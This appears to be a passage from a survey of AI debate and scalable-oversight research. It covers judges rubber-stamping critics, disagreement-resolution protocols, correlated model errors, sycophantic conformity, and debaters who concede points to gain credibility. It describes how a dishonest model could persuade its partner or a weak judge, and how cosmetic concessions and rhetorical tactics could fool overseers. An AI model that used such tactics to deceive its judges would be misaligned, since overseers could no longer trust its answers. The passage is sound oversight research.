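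The instructions may have contributed to the wrong endorsements. In the programming experiments, the critic was told that the exchange was a collaborative review, that it should agree if the solution was reasonable, and that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge went on to accept. Nobody has tested how many wrong endorsements a more suspicious critic would have avoided.

Judges tended to follow the critic's opinion. The clearest case is Opus 4.5. When it saw only the solutions to the puzzles, it accepted about 65% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. When it also saw the critic's opening statement, it accepted 99% of the correct ones and about 49% of the wrong ones. These rates were close to the critic's own, which had endorsed 97% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones.

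The June results suggest the same thing. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. Elasky and colleagues still think the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves. The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may have overlooked the same faults.

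Telling the judge to be suspicious could also cause errors. The original instructions for code warned the judge that proposers defend their own work and told it to trace the program independently. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming that one line would corrupt the last item in a list, although the line just before it prevented this. The judge then traced the same example twice and got two different results, both wrong.

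## Changing one's answer during the discussion

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could not change sides. Jiang and colleagues' protocol, disagreement resolution, asks two models that already disagree to work out which one is right, and lets both change their answers on every turn. It draws on human mediation and a conversational technique called double crux.

### Double crux

CFAR, an American organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches double crux to people who want to settle a disagreement. Suppose one person thinks that schoolchildren should wear uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. Call the disputed claim A. The two people look for a second claim, B, with three properties:

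1. They disagree about B as well.
2. The person who accepts A would give it up if B turned out to be false.
3. The person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out to be true.

B might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. For these two people, A is now true if and only if B is, so replacing A with B only helps if B is easier to check. If B is still too vague, they look for a further claim that B depends on, and continue until they reach one they can research or test.

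Sabien's *Double Crux* counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if nobody has checked B yet. Alice and Bob might agree that their program is correct if the line for empty lists comes before the division, and wrong if it comes after. Even a judge who is a poor programmer can probably see which line comes first.

To find such a claim, the participants define their terms and choose a specific test case. Each then lists their cruxes, ideally before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. When they find a match, they imagine being wrong about it to check that this would change their minds.

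Double crux can be much faster than an ordinary argument because people know better than their opponents what their own beliefs rest on. But it depends on good faith, since somebody who is trying to win has a reason to hide their real crux. Sabien describes a person who hides theirs in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping that the opponent will waste time on the other ten.

Sabien notes that no one has formally studied the technique yet. It also doesn't give participants knowledge they lack. One reader of the essay compares some attempts at the technique to arguing about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly without opening a book on surgery.

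### The protocol

Disagreement resolution has five steps:

1. Two models separately answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. The experimenters keep the question only if exactly one of them is right.
2. Each model reads the other's answer and reasoning and lists every specific conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says which side has the stronger argument, or that neither does.
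3. Each model keeps or changes its answer, rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. If the two answers now match, the discussion ends. Otherwise the models repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to five turns in all.
5. A weaker model acts as judge. It evaluates the two final positions and picks an answer, and it may overrule the models even when they agree.

The models share a goal, as in an inquiry dialogue, but here they can take back what they have said. The protocol also requires less than double crux does. The models list all their conflicts, but they don't have to find the one on which both answers depend or say what would change their minds.

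In one published example, the puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7. The models had to choose which of five numbers appears as an intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 3/7. GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3, which makes 24 but leaves out a 7.

On the first turn, GPT-4o switched from 6 to Claude's correct answer, 3/7, while Claude switched to 6 and called its own solution "overly complex". On the second turn, they both switched back. On the third, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 again and Claude kept it, having now noticed that GPT-4o's sum used only three of the numbers. The judge accepted 3/7.

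The models took three turns to find this crux and could easily have stopped too soon. If Claude had kept its answer of 6 on the second turn, GPT-4o's return to 6 would have ended the discussion in false agreement.

The same two models also debated this puzzle, and GPT-4o had to defend 6 throughout. By the fourth round it had conceded that Claude's solution was valid, but it kept arguing that fractions made the puzzle needlessly complicated. The judge chose 3/7 here too.

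### Three outcomes

The result of each turn depends on what both models do:

| Model with the right answer | Model with the wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer | Changes its answer | Agreement on the truth |
| Changes its answer | Keeps its answer | False agreement |
| Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Continued disagreement |
| Changes its answer | Changes its answer | Continued disagreement, with the sides swapped |

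Let *T* be the probability that the discussion ends in agreement on the truth, *F* the probability of false agreement and *D* the probability that the models still disagree after five turns. Let *q* be the judge's chance of choosing the right answer when they still disagree. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is

*T* + *D* × *q*.

(The formula of Jiang and colleagues also allows for a judge that occasionally rejects an agreed answer, or chooses an answer that neither model gave.)

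In a debate, neither side can change its answer, so *T* is 0, *D* is 1 and the judge's accuracy is simply *q*. If *q* is the same under both protocols, disagreement resolution does better when

*T* / (*T* + *F*) > *q*.

The left-hand side is the share of agreements that are true. If it is 70%, a judge who picks the right debater half the time would do better with disagreement resolution, while one who does so 80% of the time would do better with debate.

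### A theorem for weak judges

Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough. They assume that both models are more capable than the judge, follow instructions, and are well *calibrated*, meaning their stated confidence matches how often they are right. They also assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the models agree on.

The first assumption matters because a capable judge could become less accurate by deferring to the models. Suppose each model is right half the time and the second always adopts the first one's answer. A judge who accepts their shared answer is also right half the time, even if it could have been right 60% of the time on its own.

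Jiang and colleagues measure calibration by taking the difference between a model's confidence and 1 if its answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong, then averaging the square of that difference over many answers. If neither model's average exceeds *β*, the theorem guarantees that both finish with the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8*β*. A debate with a very weak judge gives the right answer about half the time, so the theorem guarantees an advantage over such a debate if *β* is below 1/16.

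The experiments could not meet this condition because they counted high confidence as 0.75, medium as 0.5 and low as 0.25. Even a model that was always right and highly confident would have a *β* of (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. The case for the protocol therefore depends on its experimental results.

The proof also requires the models to act on their confidence. A model that gives a wrong answer but assigns it a low probability is well calibrated, but this helps only if the model then drops the answer.

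The models Jiang and colleagues tested seem to have been highly confident most of the time, so their confidence was a poor guide to which of them was right. Jiang and colleagues report that the models were much better calibrated when they kept or adopted right answers (average scores of 0.07 to 0.14, where lower is better) than when they kept or adopted wrong ones (0.41 to 0.55). A model that reported high confidence every time would show a similar gap, scoring 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong.

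### Results

The experiment covered 620 disagreements on three sets of difficult questions. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, SuperGPQA covers 285 academic disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam has problems meant to test the limits of AI systems. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 367 of the disagreements, and the open models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking produced the other 253. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

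In the debates, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In another comparison, the two models acted as independent consultants, each writing five turns of argument without seeing the other's. The judges' accuracy was:

| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
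| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *Always accepting the better model's first answer* | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, questions and judge, and 8 of those 10 differences were statistically significant. Debate did better in the other two, both with GPT-4o and Claude, but neither difference was significant. The judge GPT-4o-mini scored 68.3% with debate and 64.7% with disagreement resolution on SuperGPQA, and the judge Gemma scored 44.3% and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam.

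Debate was a weak baseline in this experiment. On each question, one of the two models was right, so choosing between their answers at random would have scored 50%, slightly more than judges averaged after a debate. Judges did better when the two models had not read each other's arguments.

Always accepting the better model's first answer would have beaten disagreement resolution on average, without a discussion or a judge. It would have won by eight points for the pair GPT-4o and Claude, but lost by about three for GLM and Kimi. This method requires knowing which model is better, but that would not have been hard to find out, since Claude and Kimi each beat their partner on all three sets of questions.

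Jiang and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second analysis. They removed questions at random until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so that always trusting one of them would score around 50%. Disagreement resolution then averaged 64% for GLM and Kimi and 54% for GPT-4o and Claude, and it beat debate in 11 of the 12 combinations. At least GLM and Kimi, therefore, were doing more in their discussions than deferring to the stronger model.

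Humanity's Last Exam was the exception. After GPT-4o and Claude discussed its questions, the judges were right only 34% to 36% of the time in the balanced sample, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Which models changed their answers

A change of answer is useful evidence if models give up wrong answers more often than right ones. The frequencies that Jiang and colleagues report imply the following rates:

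| Model | Changed its answer when right | Changed its answer when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always switched to its partner's answer, whether its own was right or wrong, so its agreement with Claude was almost no evidence that Claude was right. Kimi was the best of the four models at judging when to switch, which helps explain why its pair gained more from discussion.

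Jiang and colleagues likewise conclude that GPT-4o was so flexible that the result depended mostly on Claude, whose calibration got worse on harder questions. In the full sample from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's first answer was right 64% of the time and GPT-4o's was right 36% of the time. After the discussion, the judges were right only about 38% of the time, so Claude must often have abandoned a right answer.

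Other work on discussions between models raises the same doubt. *Debate or Vote* (2025) finds that a simple majority vote accounts for most of the improvement that researchers usually credit to discussion. It also describes the models' changing beliefs as a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value is the same as its current one. If that description is right, discussion changes individual answers without making them more accurate on average. GPT-4o's behaviour fits this description well, but Kimi's does not. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* also reports that models tend to conform, often changing right answers to wrong ones.

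Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a more persuasive or agreeable model would make the judge less accurate. On the 126 GPQA questions for GPT-4o and Claude, they told one model either to flatter its partner or to resist agreement. The judge was right on 84 to 86 questions in every condition. They then had one model write up to four versions of each message and sent the one its partner found most persuasive. The judge was right on 84 to 90 questions in this test. No model was told to defend an answer it knew was wrong, so these results provide little evidence about deliberate deception.

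### What was left for the judge

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 607 discussions ended in agreement, and it accepted the agreed answer in 605 of them. Its accuracy therefore shows roughly how often each outcome occurred:

| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the truth | about 59% | 64–68% |
| False agreement | about 40% | 28–32% |
| Continued disagreement | under 1% | 4% |

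Around 220 of the agreed answers were wrong, and the judge overruled at most two of them. It had little basis for overruling more. It had been told to look for logical and consistent reasoning and not to rely on its own knowledge of the subject, and once the models agreed, neither final position contained an argument for the answer that one of them had dropped.

The judge had to choose between two answers in only 12 cases. The protocol therefore works more like asking two experts for a joint opinion than like a trial, and its accuracy depends almost entirely on the experts.

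This also explains why the advantage reversed with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the discussions between GPT-4o and Claude, and ranked the three judges on each set of questions by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the other two groups. A stronger judge is better at choosing between debaters, which raises *q*, but does not change what the two models agree on beforehand.

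The evidence for this reversal comes from one pair of models, and some of the judges differed little in ability. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 24.6% alone and Gemma scored 26.2%. But the reversal is consistent with Elasky and colleagues, who found that a critic helped only judges who could check its objections. Debate needs a judge who can follow the argument, but disagreement resolution mostly avoids this requirement because it leaves the judge very little to decide.

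Disagreement resolution could be dangerous if one of the models is dishonest, because that model only has to persuade its partner. A judge like GPT-4o-mini will then almost certainly accept the answer they agree on. A dishonest model is a danger in debate too, but there an honest opponent keeps objecting to the end, so the judge at least hears the objection.

### Sharing evidence without having to agree

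Debaters can also adopt each other's good points while continuing to disagree. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to finding mistakes in another model's work. In one task, a model has written a mathematics problem to fit a list of requirements, and the debaters must decide whether the problem meets them all.

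Two models first check the work separately. If they reach the same verdict, the procedure ends there. If not, each defends its own verdict before a judge, but its instructions are to seek the truth together with the other debater. On each turn, a debater must:

- propose two to four tests that would settle the question, and apply them to both sides;
- quote the relevant requirements, so that software can verify the quotations;
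- state the opponent's strongest correct point, and either accept it or explain its limits;
- name one way in which its own argument might fail;
- say how confident it is.

The judge sees the whole exchange, including whatever the debaters still dispute. Chen and colleagues compare this setup with competitive debate, in which each side tries to win, and with consensus-seeking discussion, in which the models revise their answers after reading each other's.

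They also offer a theoretical argument for their protocol. If both competitors say whatever helps their own side, their statements may carry no information, and even a perfect judge can do no better than ignore them. A judge who sees only what the models agree on loses any evidence in their disagreements. Collaborators who want to inform the judge avoid both problems.

Much of this follows from the definitions. In the argument, collaborators are debaters who are rewarded for giving the judge information, but in the experiments they are only prompted to be helpful. The argument about competition also leaves out the possibility that an opponent exposes a lie.

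An expanded version of the paper, *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2026), reports averages over ten runs. It scores the protocols by F2, a relative of F1 that penalises a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F2 = 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms).

With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters, and GPT-4o-mini also acting as judge, the scores were:

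| Method | F2 |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.81 |
| Competitive debate | 0.62 |
| Consensus-seeking discussion | 0.82 |
| Collaborative debate | 0.84 |

Across four pairings of models, collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points, but it beat consensus-seeking discussion by less than three. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the competition, and keeping the disagreement in front of the judge added little. A much weaker partner could even lower the score. Collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small scored 0.79, less than GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

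The F2 metric exaggerates the failure of competitive debate because it penalizes missed errors heavily, and competitive debate made judges flag fewer errors. About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a checker that flagged every response without reading it would raise 38 false alarms per hundred and still get an F2 of 0.89, higher than any score in the table. The scores therefore don't establish that judges in collaborative debates were better at telling good responses from bad ones.

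An analysis of the arguments supports collaborative debate more strongly. An independent rater checked the claims in disputed cases. Collaborative debates had the largest share of claims that the evidence supported, and competitive debates had the largest share that it contradicted. Competitive debaters misread the requirements in their own favour, overstated their certainty and steered the discussion towards side issues. Consensus-seeking models settled disputes largely without regard to which side was right, much as GPT-4o did in disagreement resolution.

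Collaboration also helped only when the debaters made different mistakes. When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, collaborative and competitive debate each did worse than the model working alone.

When Chen and colleagues changed the judge, the F2 score moved by 0.03 points in collaborative debates and by 23 points in competitive ones. They take this as a sign that collaborative debaters produce balanced arguments that any competent judge can evaluate. It could also mean that the debaters had conceded so much to each other that the judge had little left to decide, as in disagreement resolution.

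## When agreement tells the judge something

When debaters have settled most of a dispute, the judge has to decide how far to trust the claims they agree on. The 2019 OpenAI rules let the judge take these claims as true, on the assumption that at least one debater is honest.

Barnes and colleagues knew that the assumption could be false. They argued that if honesty beats every lie, it is still the best strategy no matter how the judge handles a debate between two liars. But they had not worked out how the assumption would affect training, where two liars might well debate each other.

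Honest debaters can also both be wrong. This hardly mattered in 2019, because the team chose physics questions that its debaters could reliably answer. On harder questions, the value of agreement depends on how often the two debaters make the same mistake.

### The chance that an agreed answer is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and Alice and Bob each choose the right one 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 64/68 = 94% of the time.

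Now suppose that in half of all cases they act as one model, which is also right 80% of the time, and that they answer independently in the other half. Their agreement becomes more frequent and less reliable:

| Alice and Bob act as one model | Both right | Both wrong | They agree | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| In half of all cases | 72% | 12% | 84% | 86% |
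| Always | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, Bob adds nothing to what the judge would have learned from Alice alone. A judge who sees two debaters constantly agree can't tell from this whether they are both very good or just very similar.

The strength of Bob's agreement as evidence depends on how much more often he agrees with Alice when she is right than when she is wrong. If their mistakes are independent, he agrees with 80% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones, a ratio of 4. Alice's odds of being right were already 4 to 1, and Bob's agreement raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. In the second row, he agrees with 90% of her right answers and 60% of her wrong ones, so the ratio is 1.5 and her odds rise only to 6 to 1.

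Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers, because two mistaken models may choose different ones. With four options, two independent models that agree would be right 98% of the time if they chose at random among the wrong answers when mistaken, but real models don't choose at random.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another set of questions, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

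Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They take the agreement between two models, subtract what their accuracy alone would produce, and divide by the most that could have been left over:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For Alice and Bob, the expected agreement is 68%. If they act as one model half the time, they agree in 84% of cases, so their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures near misses. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, although Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers.

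The judge may also share the debaters' mistakes. Goel and colleagues had models mark each other's written answers without a key, and each judge favoured models similar to itself. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. If the judge resembles the debaters, it is less likely to notice when they are both wrong.

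These studies used models from 2024 and earlier, but later ones have not escaped the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *k* models vote and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, they are worth about

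*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent votes. Here *r* was 0.39, so nine models were worth 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may be a consistent difference in how models and people read a sentence.

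That explanation is less plausible for questions of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84% accurate, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions, but a judge who counted votes would often have rejected it.

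Multiple-choice tests may hide some shared failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds almost no multiple-choice science questions that all of them got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that every model got wrong, so any answer the models agreed on for those questions was false.

### Choosing a second model

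Developers might hope to avoid shared mistakes by taking the two debaters from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two models' chances of accepting a false claim, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

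*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If Alice and Bob each accept 20% of false claims, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*r*. Setting *r* to 0.5 gives the 12% in the second row of the table above.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For Alice and Bob, that would reduce joint mistakes from about 10% to 8% and make their agreement right 89% of the time instead of 88%. The benefit in the experiment was no larger, with both models accepting 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they did not. With a second way of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The rate at which both models accepted false claims varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, so developers would gain more from looking for an accurate second model than from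 looking for one from another company.

A judge can catch some shared errors without knowing the subject. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they are both wrong about one of them. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the check cannot distinguish from agreement on the truth.

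Copies of a single model, the usual choice for debate, are likely to share the most mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an exercise in which 53 people put difficult questions to models 50 times each. On 77% of the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and those answers were wrong in 48% of cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the questions, and those answers were wrong in 36% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more often but was no more accurate, and its agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was correct.

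### Why talking weakens the evidence

In all these studies, the models answered separately. In a debate, Bob may hear Alice's case before he agrees with her, and then his answer is no longer a separate check on hers.

Suppose Alice and Bob answer 100 questions and their mistakes are independent. Before they talk, they agree on 68 questions and are right about 64 of them. On the other 32, exactly one of them is right. If they then talk until they agree about everything, and the one who is right prevails in half of those 32 discussions, they finish with 64 + 16 = 80 right answers. The judge now sees agreement on all 100 questions, but the agreed answers are no more reliable than Alice's were alone. If the one who is right prevails three quarters of the time, the agreed answers are 88% accurate. To make them as reliable as the answers Alice and Bob agreed on before talking, the one who is right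 would have to prevail 94% of the time.

The discussion may have done no harm in this example, but it mixed 68 questions on which the two models reached the same answer separately with 32 on which one switched to the other's answer. A judge with a record of their first answers can tell the two groups apart, and that record is easy to make. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments fall somewhere between answering separately and answering after a discussion, because they saw a solution but heard no argument for it.

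Talking can also give the judge evidence, which is better than agreement. If Alice persuades Bob by pointing to a line in the program, the judge can look at the line. The judge then relies on that evidence and doesn't need to know how easily Bob changes his mind.

### What happens when models discuss

Research on group discussion provides many measurements of how often the right side prevails. Du and colleagues introduced the best-known method in 2023, which they called multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. There is no judge, and no copy has to defend a position. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reports that copies that debated and converged were more accurate.

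A group can also vote before anyone talks, so a fair test of discussion compares the votes taken before and after it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* does this for ten groups of three models on three sets of questions. Discussion lowered the accuracy of the vote in 21 of the 30 comparisons, once by 12 points, though many of the differences were too small to mean much. All ten groups got worse at common-sense questions, while six got better at primary-school mathematics.

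One suspected cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree in order to please. Training on people's ratings can encourage it, since people like to hear that they are right. Julian Michael told Quanta Magazine about models that apologise when a user contradicts them and then accept that two plus two is five. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that models are also sycophantic towards each other, and that groups of them then settle on an answer too early and do worse than a single model.

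The effect can be very strong in small models. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams made up of ten copies of a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the worst case, copies adopted the team's most common answer 85.5% of the time. Reading the work of two teammates was enough to produce high conformity. On up to 32% of the problems, at least one copy had found the right answer but the team voted for another. Copies that reviewed their own work alone were at least as accurate as those that talked to each other, and used less than half as much text. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges. When a group of three copies started out divided, the copy with the right verdict abandoned it in response to wrong arguments in 35% to 40% of cases.

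But a changed answer is not always a sign of conformity. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed and asked every copy to answer again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning. Copies that reconsidered alone changed 37% of their answers. A study that counted every change after a discussion as conformity would therefore include changes that the copies would have made without the group.

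When the model had kept its answer after reconsidering it privately, it still switched to another copy's answer 29% of the time after seeing the others' choices without any reasons. This may be sensible, since other models' choices are some evidence. But GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on how many peers agreed. When the experimenters chose what four peers would answer, GPT-4o was right 14% of the time if one peer had the right answer and 89% of the time if three did.

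Hao and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for how many peers supported the first answer, copies switched from a wrong answer to a right one 33% of the time when a peer offered one, and from a right answer to a wrong one 24% of the time. The ratio is about 1.4, so a switch was weak evidence for the new answer. Over the whole set of questions, the group's first vote was 76.2% accurate, and accuracy rose to 77.35% whether the copies read each other's reasoning or reconsidered alone.

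### The case for letting models talk

*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports better results from discussion. Li, Liu and Yuen had groups of three copies of the same model answer multiple-choice questions and then discuss them for three rounds. In 6,525 discussions among open models, the majority answer changed from right to wrong 251 times and from wrong to right 804 times. Stopping every discussion after the first vote would have made the groups 8.5 percentage points less accurate.

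The balance differs greatly from model to model:

| Models | What changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models (Li and colleagues) | Group's answer after discussion | 251 | 804 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort (Li and colleagues) | Group's answer after discussion | 43 | 78 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (Li and colleagues) | Group's answer after discussion | 87 | 42 |
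| GPT-4o (Hao and colleagues) | One copy's answer after thinking again alone | 452 | 727 |
| GPT-4o (Hao and colleagues) | One copy's answer after seeing the others' choices | 295 | 349 |

(The last row includes only copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone.)

How often a model revises its answers is a poor guide to whether the revisions are improvements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but groups of Claude lost 2% of their correct majority answers and groups of Llama lost 8%. Models that reason at length before answering still made changes both for the better and for the worse, though gpt-oss-20b made fewer of each when it reasoned for longer.

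In a follow-up, Li and colleagues compared discussion with private revision, starting both from the same first answers. Groups that talked were 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate when every tied vote counted as wrong. When ties were scored as the average result of picking at random among the tied answers, the difference shrank to between 1.6 points in favour of talking and 0.4 points against. Much of the measured gain therefore came from breaking ties. Breaking ties is useful to a group that must produce an answer, but a judge who sees three copies agree at the end may not realise that they started with three different answers.

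### Debaters who will not give way

Models behave very differently when told to win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. One side has to lose, so the two estimates should add up to about 100%.

Before reading anything from their opponents, the models put their chance of winning at 73% on average, and by the end of the debate this had risen to 83%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. When copies of one model debated each other, their average estimate rose from 64% to 75%, although they were told that their opponent was equally capable. Even when they were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate rose from 50% to 57%. An earlier study of university debaters found an average of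 65%, but with much more variation between people.

These models were predicting a verdict, and they might have been less confident that their side was right. The experimenters also assigned the sides, and the questions had no agreed answer. But a debater that grows more confident whatever its opponent says is unlikely to concede.

One of the ten was GPT-4o mini, which was 75% confident of winning at the start of these debates. The same model was also in the discussions in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, where its groups often became less accurate after their members read each other's answers. The instructions probably account for much of the contrast, because the discussion prompt presented the other answers as "additional advice", while in the debates they came from an opponent.

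A judge can learn little from a debater who accepts almost every claim or almost none. Suppose Alice makes a claim that is as likely to be true as false. If Bob accepts 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones, his acceptance raises the probability that this one is true from 50% to just 51%. If he accepts 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, it rises to 86%. If he accepts almost nothing, a concession from him might be quite informative, but the judge will hardly ever get one. Developers who want useful concessions therefore have to measure how often a debater accepts true claims and false claims separately, because a good debater and a useless one could have the same overall rate of agreement.

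### Conceding in order to be believed

A debater may also concede a point to look fair. Suppose Alice admits that the variable names in her program are confusing, then insists that the program handles empty lists correctly. The admission is true, but it doesn't hurt her case because the dispute is not about names. She makes it because she expects it to help her win, as when debaters cede objections that matter little. The judge may still trust her more about empty lists as a result.

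At first, the judge might be right to give Alice credit for volunteering an admission. If honest debaters volunteer such admissions 80% of the time and dishonest ones 20% of the time, an admission raises the probability that Alice is honest from 50% to 80%. But training rewards whatever wins over the judge, so dishonest debaters would learn to make admissions just as often as honest ones. After that, admissions would no longer help the judge tell who is honest, and a judge who still gave credit for them would be easier to fool.

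Research on persuasion between people suggests that admitting opposing arguments does little to persuade an audience unless the speaker also refutes them. A *two-sided message* mentions arguments against its own position, while a one-sided message leaves them out. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of many experiments found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages when they refuted the opposing arguments, and audiences found them more credible. Two-sided messages that didn't refute the opposing arguments were, on the whole, slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages. Advertising was a partial exception, since unrefuted admissions made advertisements more credible but no more persuasive.

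Alice's remark about the names admits a point without refuting it, so these results suggest that it could win her some trust without winning her the argument. She would gain more from raising Bob's best objection herself and answering it. The comparison with debate is loose, though, because audiences in such experiments typically hear from only one side. When Bob is going to raise an objection anyway, Alice loses less by conceding it than an advertiser does by mentioning a fault customers might never have noticed.

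*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested other tactics that leave the evidence unchanged, this time with an opponent present. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The experimenters rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four tactics: fixing an early impression in the reader's mind, arguing fallaciously, using jargon or adding length. Each of 369 people then read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

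The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but each was based on too few people to be statistically significant. The average is probably higher than it would be for tactics chosen at random, since the experimenters kept only debates in which the tactic had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges. None of the tactics was a concession, but the result shows that presentation can sway people even when an opponent can reply, which makes it more plausible that a well-placed concession could too.

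Of the people who could say afterwards which side had used a tactic, 48% had believed that side, compared with 63% of the others. Noticing the tactic may have protected them. But they were asked about this after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had disbelieved it. Only about 30% identified the right side, and a sensible admission would presumably be harder to recognise as a tactic than a page of jargon.

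Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier.

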